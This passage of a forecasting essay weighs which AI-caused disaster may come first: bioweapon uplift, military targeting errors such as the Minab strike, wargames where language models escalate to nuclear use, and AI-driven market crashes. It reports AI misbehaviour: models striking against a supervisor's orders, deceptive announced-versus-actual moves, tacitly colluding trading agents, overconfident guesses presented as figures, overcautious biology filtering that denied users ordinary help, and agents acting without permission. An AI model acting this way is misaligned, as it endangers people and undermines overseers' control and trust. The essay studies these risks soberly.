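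The testers' comments help explain why a model that beats virologists on a written test can still be a poor guide for a novice. Mythos 5.1 proposed overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and played down practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew the subject caught these errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests that AI currently helps people with some training more than it helps novices. The Active Site trial couldn't measure that difference because it recruited only novices.

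When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored an average of 0.64 on planning a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that leading models had become better than people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

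These tests mostly cover advice and planning, and the largest trial of laboratory work found little benefit from AI. Nobody has run a similar trial with trained biologists, who are the people most able to use AI for an attack, so the least is known about how much it would help them in practice.

### Few people want an epidemic

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the standard example of how hard it is to make biological weapons. According to estimates cited by Righetti, it was worth between $500 million and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its members failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax. They then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which they released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people.

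One reply is that Aum had money but lacked expertise, which AI now offers. The 2001 US anthrax letters, which killed five people, fit this explanation. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a government scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years and didn't need a lot of money. But he also had a professional laboratory and access to the bacteria, which a chatbot can't supply.

Such attacks are also rare because people who want to kill usually have easier means, and AI doesn't change that. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, adjusted for inflation, on the attacks of 11 September 2001, less than a sixtieth of what Aum spent. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. An epidemic also can't be aimed. It would probably reach the attackers' own families and supporters, which makes it useless to most groups with a political goal.

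This leaves people who want mass death for its own sake, and nobody knows how many there are. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, put the number of cases at five. These cases show that people with scientific training, who could make the most of a model's advice, are already using it for sensitive work. They don't establish that anybody intended an attack, because research that could support a weapon often also has a peaceful purpose.

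### How much safeguards would help

The experts in the institute's 2025 survey thought protective measures could remove most of the added danger. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

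Anthropic's recent models show that a company can impose strong restrictions, but that these restrictions have drawbacks. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, at first passed so many biology questions to a weaker model that ordinary users lost useful help with their health and studies. In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut these diversions by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

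A company can't impose such limits on a model that anybody can download. As open-weight models improve, the experts' 0.4% becomes less relevant, because that estimate depends on the most capable models staying private. Gounder also points out that no law required Anthropic to act in the five cases. But quite a few scientists consider the present measures sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

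### First, worst, or first above a high death toll

LEAP's median expert implied a 16% chance of an AI-caused disaster by 2031, or about 3% a year. After seeing the trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a 0.2% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. As a rough estimate, if all of that outbreak risk were due to AI, such outbreaks would make up about 7% of the yearly risk of a first disaster.

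The 2025 survey allows a much higher share. Of the experts' 1.5%, 0.3 percentage points of risk would exist without the AI advance. The remaining 1.2 points, which AI would have caused, equal 40% of LEAP's yearly rate. Both shares combine answers from different groups and leave out biological attacks that kill between 50 and 100,000 people. But even at the higher share, some other kind of disaster is more likely than not to come first.

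Timing also counts against a biological attack coming first. Somebody who wanted to cause an epidemic would need months to equip a laboratory and learn to use it, whereas a hacker can use a new model at once. After an outbreak, investigators would have to establish that the release was deliberate and that the attacker couldn't have managed without AI. Scientists and governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so an AI-caused epidemic could be the first disaster and go unrecognised for years.

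A failed biological attack would probably come before a successful one, which weakens the argument that there would be no smaller event first. Righetti assumes that one release in five causes an epidemic. With the assumed AI help, Righetti's figures imply a release about once every 20 years and an epidemic about once a century. Some of the releases that don't cause an epidemic could still kill dozens of people or lead the police to a laboratory. Attackers might also infect themselves or be caught while buying equipment.

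The case for a biological attack is much stronger as a prediction of the worst AI-caused disaster than of the first. Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths is far more than a failed control system or a disabled hospital network could plausibly cause, and the AI executives who name a pathogen as their greatest fear may well be right. The case is also fairly strong for the first disaster to kill more than a million people, because nearly all software failures and cyberattacks would kill fewer. At that scale, the main alternative to an epidemic would be a war between nuclear powers.

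## The case for a military accident or escalation

In war, people already have permission to kill and the weapons to do it, so one mistake can cause a disaster. A missile aimed at the wrong building can kill more than 50 people in seconds. Armed forces use AI decision-support software, which proposes targets, assessments or actions to a human who decides. LEAP's forecasters ranked military systems just behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

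*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. If planners had mistaken a crowded civilian building for a military one in one case out of 1,000, the first month would have included 13 such strikes.

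Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. The time available depends partly on the number of staff. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 21 analysts one eight-hour shift. If each check took four hours, because analysts had to compare old and new satellite images and search public records, it would take 500 analysts. A government that buys software to find targets faster but doesn't hire more people to check them creates a structural cause of error.

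### How a military disaster could unfold

An outdated record can lead to a misidentified target. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it has since become a clinic. Software combines the record with other intelligence, ranks the site and matches it with an available weapon. The officer on duty sees a high score and little sign of the record's age, and approves the strike. The missile works as intended and hits the clinic. Feldstein warns that because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects.

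Two automated systems could also react to each other. Suppose rival navies patrol a strait with drones and automated air defences. Jamming pushes one side's drone off course, towards an enemy ship. The ship's software classifies the drone as an attacker and switches on its targeting radar. The drone's software treats the radar as a sign that the ship is about to fire, so it fires first, and the ship fires back at every drone in range. Both systems have followed their rules, and the exchange is over before either government knows about it. This could happen only if both sides had let software fire without asking a person. No well-known incident has followed this pattern, so the case is mostly theoretical. The military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe could get into a similar exchange.

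Bad advice from AI could push leaders towards escalation even if no weapon were automated and the final decision remained theirs. In a crisis, one AI tool might estimate an 80% chance that a rival is about to attack, while another drafts possible responses and ranks negotiation so low that staff leave it out of the options they give the president. With 15 minutes to decide, the president might pick the mildest remaining option, moving missiles closer to the border. The rival's own software could then raise its estimate of an attack.

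### What people did with older machines

Military automation is much older than modern AI, and four incidents show different ways for people and machines to fail together.

| Incident | What the machine reported | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, September 1983 | Warning satellites detected one American missile launch, then four more | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm | 0 |
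| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | The combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly showed an aircraft climbing | Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and he ordered an attack | 290 |
| British Tornado jet, March 2003 | An American Patriot air-defence battery classified the jet as an incoming missile | The crew accepted the classification and fired | 2 |
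| US Navy Hornet jet, April 2003 | A Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist | Soldiers readied the launchers, and the battery fired | 1 |

No simple rule about trusting machines would have prevented all the deaths, because the *Vincennes* crew killed 290 people by acting against a correct display and the Patriot crews killed three by acting on incorrect ones.

Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The *Vincennes* crew had less chance to think because they were fighting Iranian gunboats. One operator had also linked the airliner to a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft.

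After the Patriot shootdowns, a task force of the US Defense Science Board found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. Both made sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitating for seconds could be fatal. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that campaign, so even a very rare error had many chances to occur. Safety engineers worry about similar over-reliance in civilian control rooms, but with the Patriot a wrong classification led directly to a launch.

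### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to test whether language models would give escalatory advice. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations.

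"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action that five language models took in simulated wargames, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario with no initial attack. There, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions.

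Newer models escalated much further in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

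In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes rather than for destroying a country. In 76%, at least one side threatened a full strategic attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

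GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. After one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. If real decision-support systems behaved like this, two governments that followed their advice could keep escalating against each other even if neither wanted a war.

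A third experiment tested single decisions instead of running a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Most of these answers were threats, and the highest rate of nuclear use was 1.9%, for Gemini.

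The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. A 10% chance per decision would raise that to 96%. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a model that seems restrained in a single test could still recommend something disastrous during a long confrontation.

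### What a simulation can show about real advice

These percentages don't estimate how often a real adviser would recommend nuclear war. The scenarios, which Payne calls "deliberately artificial", had fictional states and rules for winning. In some, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models may have treated the scenarios much like a board game, in which sacrificing a city harms no one. No generals, allies or diplomats were there to object. The companies have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

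Comparing models with people would help separate the effects of the game from those of the models. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame, without nuclear weapons, in which models could make more aggressive choices than national-security experts. This suggests that the game's rules don't fully explain the aggression, at least for the models tested.

The experiments are better evidence that the advice is unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese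 than in English. An officer who asks such a model once can't know whether a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In a real system, such disobedience could be misalignment rather than bad advice. However, it couldn't kill anyone unless a government had connected the model to weapons.

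### Whether a promise of human control is enough

Governments say they won't connect AI to nuclear weapons in this way. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the same principle.

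These commitments make an automated launch less likely, but they cover only the final decision. Governments can keep them while using AI for early warning, intelligence and drafting options. In 1983, Soviet leaders had full control over whether to launch, but a false report could still have led them to launch. Petrov helped prevent that by questioning the report before it could reach them as a confirmed attack.

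The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also recommends safeguards for the earlier stages, both in military decision support and in systems close to nuclear weapons: independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the systems. Some of these measures would also help with conventional strikes, where a good log could show what the software proposed and what the officer saw.

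### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. A preliminary military investigation found that the United States carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings in late November.

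It is fairly clear that the basic error was an outdated American target record. The school building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting system, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited by The Decoder. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence because they were rushing to supply targets (report carried by KEYT).

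AI's role in the error is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave the same view and blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school.

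In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises this account, but its headline overstates it. The later account drew on a longer investigation, but outsiders can't check it until the Pentagon publishes the review.

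Reports also disagree about what the software did. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report establishes that an AI system picked the school.

The strike could have happened without AI, because the outdated record would have misled human planners too. In 1991, American planners mistook a Baghdad air-raid shelter for a military command post and killed more than 400 civilians. But without AI, the military might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and had more time to act on the warnings. AI therefore plausibly contributed to the deaths at Minab, though it hasn't been proven that they depended on it. If AI did contribute, the strike was an accident with a structural cause,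 since there is no evidence that any system was pursuing its own aim.

### Whether AI will reduce targeting errors

Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. The US military seems to agree. Its Middle East command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

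This could work if the software looks for reasons not to strike, such as by searching for a school's website or comparing recent images with old ones. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors happen faster.

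*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The rise in civilian deaths isn't by itself evidence that the software was at fault, because fighting can intensify for other reasons. But AI could make each strike more accurate and still increase total errors if it also lets armies attack many more targets.

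### Whether the first disaster has already happened

Minab's death toll is well above the 50 deaths in LEAP's threshold and the 100 in Manifold's. It would count under a definition that accepts any "AI-assisted" event, but it is unclear whether it would count under one that requires AI to have been necessary. Carlini's test of primary fault would probably exclude it, because commanders reportedly overrode the warnings. Commanders are also legally responsible for the strikes they approve, though that doesn't establish whether the deaths would have occurred without AI.

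LEAP's forecasters answered about three months after the strike and apparently didn't count it as the event they were forecasting. But Bloomberg hadn't yet reported that over-reliance on AI had played a part.

The evidence that the threshold has already been crossed is stronger in Gaza. In October 2023, an Israeli airstrike in Jabalia killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The monitoring group Airwars counted more than 125 civilian deaths. The *New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Israeli intelligence could not find Biari until officers used an AI tool to estimate his location from his phone calls. If that is right, the deaths probably wouldn't have happened at that time and place without AI, although Israel might have found Biari later by other means.

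Most forecasters would probably still not call the Jabalia strike an AI disaster. The tool did what its users wanted, and commanders chose to bomb a crowded area. The strike was not a software accident or a case of misalignment, and whether it was misuse depends on a legal and moral judgement about the attack. But it could count as an AI disaster under a definition that requires only that many people died who would otherwise have lived.

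Other reports from Gaza concern many smaller strikes. In April 2024, the magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the officers' account is accurate, the deaths would pass most thresholds only if forecasters added separate strikes together.

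In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves towards a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator. In those final moments, the software acts more independently than a system that only proposes targets. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But most small drones carry too little explosive to kill 50 people at once, so a single mistake is less likely to count as a disaster.

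The clearest known link between AI and mistaken killings comes from a much smaller attack. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. According to Shabibi, few people knew at the time that the military was using Maven's software.

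Military secrecy could hide AI's part in a deadly strike for years, and investigators may never get to examine the site or the logs in a war zone. A military disaster could therefore easily come first without being recognised as AI-caused. Forecasters have good reason to rank it below a cyberattack or a failed control system if they are predicting the first event that governments and the public will agree to call an AI disaster.

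## The case for a financial-market failure

Computer programs already do much of the trading on large stock exchanges, and people who expect a market failure argue that AI will make these programs act more alike, and too fast for anyone to supervise. A crash also needs no weapon, pathogen or break-in. AI's part in a crash would be easier to trace than its part in a missile strike, because prices are public and brokers keep records of the orders they handle.

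Gary Gensler made the best-known forecast of this kind. In October 2023, while he was chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, he told the *Financial Times* that an AI-driven financial crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable" unless regulators acted. He expected investigators to find afterwards that many firms had relied on the same model or the same source of data. The forecast runs until 2033, and he never said how large the crisis would be.

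### How similar models could turn a small fall into a crash

Suppose several funds hold the same shares and use the same AI model to limit their losses. Using it, each fund sells $200 million of shares for every 1% fall in the price. Every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.8%, and nobody else trades.

If five funds use the model and bad news lowers the price by 2%, they sell $2 billion between them. This lowers the price by another 1.6%, so they sell $1.6 billion more, which lowers it by another 1.28%. The falls get smaller each time and add up to 10%, five times the original fall.

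| Funds using the model | Further fall triggered by each 1% fall | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.80% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.96% | 50% |
| 7 | 1.12% | No limit until buyers appear or trading stops |

Adding the sixth fund turns a 10% fall into a 50% one, even though it is no bigger or more reckless than the first. A supervisor who examined any one fund on its own would see a sensible rule for limiting losses.

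Simpler rules have had a similar effect. Before the crash of 19 October 1987, many large American investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell. Their selling contributed to that day's 22.6% fall in the Dow Jones share index.

The example's least realistic assumption is that nobody buys. Falling prices attract bargain hunters, and some of them will use AI too. Funds also have a reason to avoid copying one another, because a strategy earns less as more people use it. That incentive gives less protection in a panic, when managers care more about keeping their funds alive than about trading differently from others.

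### Agents that learn to profit from instability

An agent told only to maximise profit might learn that it earns most when prices swing widely, and then place orders that widen the swings. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, described this danger in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). One of its members, Hall, had already explored how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024).

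Trading agents may also learn to collude without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had simple learning programs trade in simulated markets. The programs learned to compete less and made larger profits than they would have under competition. In some markets, each program learned to respond to a rival's aggressive trading with its own. In others, all the programs learned to avoid aggressive trades after a few unlucky results.

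In November 2026, Hall warned that AI agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Collusion mostly costs other investors money gradually, and would contribute to a crash only if the agents also stopped buying at the same time.

### Faster withdrawals and shared suppliers

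Bank runs have already become faster without AI. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. Most of them had to hear the bad news and decide to act, whereas AI agents managing people's savings could notice such news and move the money within minutes, even at night.

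The Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility in November 2026 and said it could happen even if every agent worked as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). For example, an agent works as intended when it moves its owner's savings out of a weak bank. For now, some banks restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann, in *AI Financial Crises* (2024), apply similar reasoning to the banks themselves. In a crisis, a bank can "stay" and continue to lend and trade, or "run" and sell assets and hoard cash. If it expects others to run, it does best to run first. They argue that AI could make this choice so quickly that a crisis that once took days or weeks would take minutes or hours. Central banks often arrange rescues over a weekend, which would be too slow. Danielsson and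 Uthemann recommend that central banks use AI themselves and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically. They also think AI could calm a minor scare if the banks' systems all find no reason to run.

Reliance on a few AI suppliers could make firms with different strategies fail together. If a supplier's update caused its model to misread a central bank's announcement, every customer's agent might make the same bad trade. If the supplier went offline, all the agents that used its model to quote prices would stop at the same time, perhaps when sellers most needed a buyer.

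### Why two earlier failures did limited damage

The best-known precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which American regulators reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2.32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to American share prices. The company had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

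The Dow fell by about 9% at its lowest point, temporarily erasing roughly $1 trillion in share value, and the episode lasted about 36 minutes. Some economists doubt that the fund's program mattered so much, and American prosecutors later also blamed fake orders from a London trader, Navinder Sarao.

At 2.45 p.m., the futures exchange's safety system helped end the crash by stopping trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, a few to one cent, but the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell, so investors had good reason to buy once they had time to look.

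Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software installation. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth started running an old function that didn't register when it had filled an order. While handling 212 customer orders, that server made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 shares involved, so most of the loss remained, and outside investors had to rescue the firm. Other investors were barely affected, partly because Knight's staff could shut the system down.

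American exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast, and they halt the whole market if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. In the seven-fund example, such a halt would give managers time to override the model and bargain hunters time to arrive. But halts can backfire. In January 2016, traders in China rushed to sell before a new market-wide halt could be triggered, and China dropped the rule after four days.

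Halts also do little outside the exchanges. A bank can't cancel withdrawals made in a panic, and no single mechanism can halt trading in government bonds or private loans. In September 2022, British pension funds with similar borrowing strategies had to sell government bonds as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. An AI-driven crisis that started in such a market would be more likely to last than another flash crash.

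### How AI traders behave in experiments

Current language models seem less prone to panic than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes simulated markets in which human traders regularly inflate large bubbles. AI traders produced no such bubbles and kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value. Their strategies also varied less than people's. This similarity is harmless when the asset's value is known, as it was in the experiment, but it could be dangerous with real shares if every agent makes the same wrong estimate.

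Lee (2026) describes a Federal Reserve experiment that tested herding directly. In it, 32 AI agents, each simulated by averaging the answers of four language models, did a trading task designed for people. In one version, the price always reflected what earlier traders knew, so copying them was not profitable. In another, the price adjusted too slowly, so copying could be profitable. The agents relied mainly on their own information, more so than people had. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, they copied other traders where doing so was profitable.

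Most fund managers would give their agents that instruction. *Can large language models trade?*, by Lopez-Lira, describes a simulated stock market in which AI traders followed their instructions closely. An agent told to sell after a 5% fall may therefore do so even if the model behind it could recognise a bargain.

None of these experiments included real money, borrowing or a crisis in which other firms were failing. In *Project Logos* (2026), which is still under way, the Bank for International Settlements and the British and German central banks aim to fill part of this gap by observing AI portfolio managers in a simulated market.

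### How much control firms have handed over

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a conference in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk tasks such as research. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of the financial firms that completed it had agents that could act within set limits. Business Quarter reports that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't separate trading from other work.

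A year earlier, Hall had told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, 2025). Breeden, by contrast, said in her speech that expecting a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and suggested that regulators might need a switch to stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

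The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed ones took more than a year. There were few AI-driven funds, though, and their frequent trading doesn't show that they would all sell at the same time.

### Why financial watchdogs worry more about a cyberattack

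Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers published on 31 August 2026, he called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy*). His two previous letters focused on other dangers, such as private credit and the conflict in the Middle East, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

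Bailey was especially concerned about the small number of technology companies that serve many banks (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). An attack on one of them could damage confidence in the whole system. He told firms to prepare for several institutions failing at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*) and to be able to rebuild their main systems on empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*).

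The official who watches over markets therefore seems to expect AI to harm finance through a cyberattack before it does through trading. This is an inference, because the FSB press release (2026) doesn't mention AI trading. Breeden made the comparison more directly in a speech that discussed cyberattacks, AI trading and AI payments. She called cyberattacks her "most proximate" concern for financial stability.

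The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* goes further than Bailey, who called such attacks the most immediate danger, which needn't be the largest. It also presents a similar IMF warning from earlier in 2026 as independent support, which may be fair. But Bailey's and Breeden's statements shouldn't count as independent of each other, because she is his deputy at the Bank. Both also spoke after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown what AI could do with software flaws, while AI trading had produced no comparable surprise.

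An attack could still cause a financial crisis. If hackers corrupted a large bank's records, other banks might stop lending to it because they couldn't tell what it owed, and customers of similar banks might withdraw their money. Forecasters would probably record this as a cyberattack on infrastructure, so Bailey's warning strengthens the case that such an attack will come first, even though the worst losses might occur in the markets.

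### A crash about AI and a crash caused by AI

Bailey also warned about a separate danger, investors' enthusiasm for AI companies. AI companies and the large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, so trouble at one could spread to the rest. Borrowers issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026).

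On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. These were doubts about AI companies' prospects, which investors could have without any AI system doing anything to cause them.

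A careless counterfactual test would count this fall in AI companies' shares as AI-caused, because those companies would not exist without AI. A better test would count a loss only if it resulted from something an AI system did, such as placing an order or giving false advice. Investigators could ask whether prices would have fallen about as far if people had made all the trades.

It won't always be clear whether AI caused a crash, because automated trading can deepen a fall that began with people's doubts about AI. Automated trading can do this without using AI. Some funds, for example, promise investors twice the daily return of a share index. With $1 billion of investors' money, such a fund borrows enough to hold $2 billion of shares. After a 5% fall, the shares are worth $1.9 billion and the investors' stake is worth $900 million, so the fund must sell $100 million of shares to return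 to a ratio of two to one. If AI agents sold alongside such funds, they could be responsible for only the additional fall they caused.

### Whether paper losses should count

The American stock market is worth more than $60 trillion, so a 0.2% fall is a paper loss of more than $100 billion. Falls that large happen on many ordinary days. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion before recovering within minutes. If paper losses counted, that loss would have passed LEAP's financial threshold.

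Manifold's rule avoids this problem by excluding crashes that soon reverse, but how long a loss lasts is also an imperfect guide to harm. After the 1987 crash, the Dow took almost two years to regain its peak, while the American economy kept growing. Trading losses are also partly transfers. Much of what Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its orders.

It would be better to count the consequences outside the market, such as lost production, bankruptcies and people who can't get at their savings. These take longer to measure and are harder to attribute to AI. By this standard, a repeat of the flash crash wouldn't come close to any of the usual thresholds.

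If forecasters instead counted a firm's own losses, an AI trading error could be among the first disasters to reach a $1 billion threshold, since Knight lost nearly half that much in 45 minutes. To do $100 billion of damage to the wider economy, a crash would probably have to bring down banks or stop companies from borrowing. Governments can usually prevent that by lending to banks and guaranteeing deposits, unless withdrawals are so fast that the banks fail first.

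## The case for AI agents acting beyond human control

People who expect a loss of control to come first fear that an agent with a legitimate task will take a harmful step nobody asked for, and that people will fail to stop it in time. This excludes cases where agents do what their owners want, even if they could empty a bank that way. A disaster caused by loss of control would not need a hacker, terrorist or hostile state. Few people have both the skill and the will to cause a disaster, but companies run enormous numbers of agents, and only a few would have to go badly wrong.

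Until 2026 this argument was largely theoretical. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported agents that had acted against real organisations without permission. None of these events was a disaster, and people regained control each time.

### How an ordinary task leads to unauthorised steps

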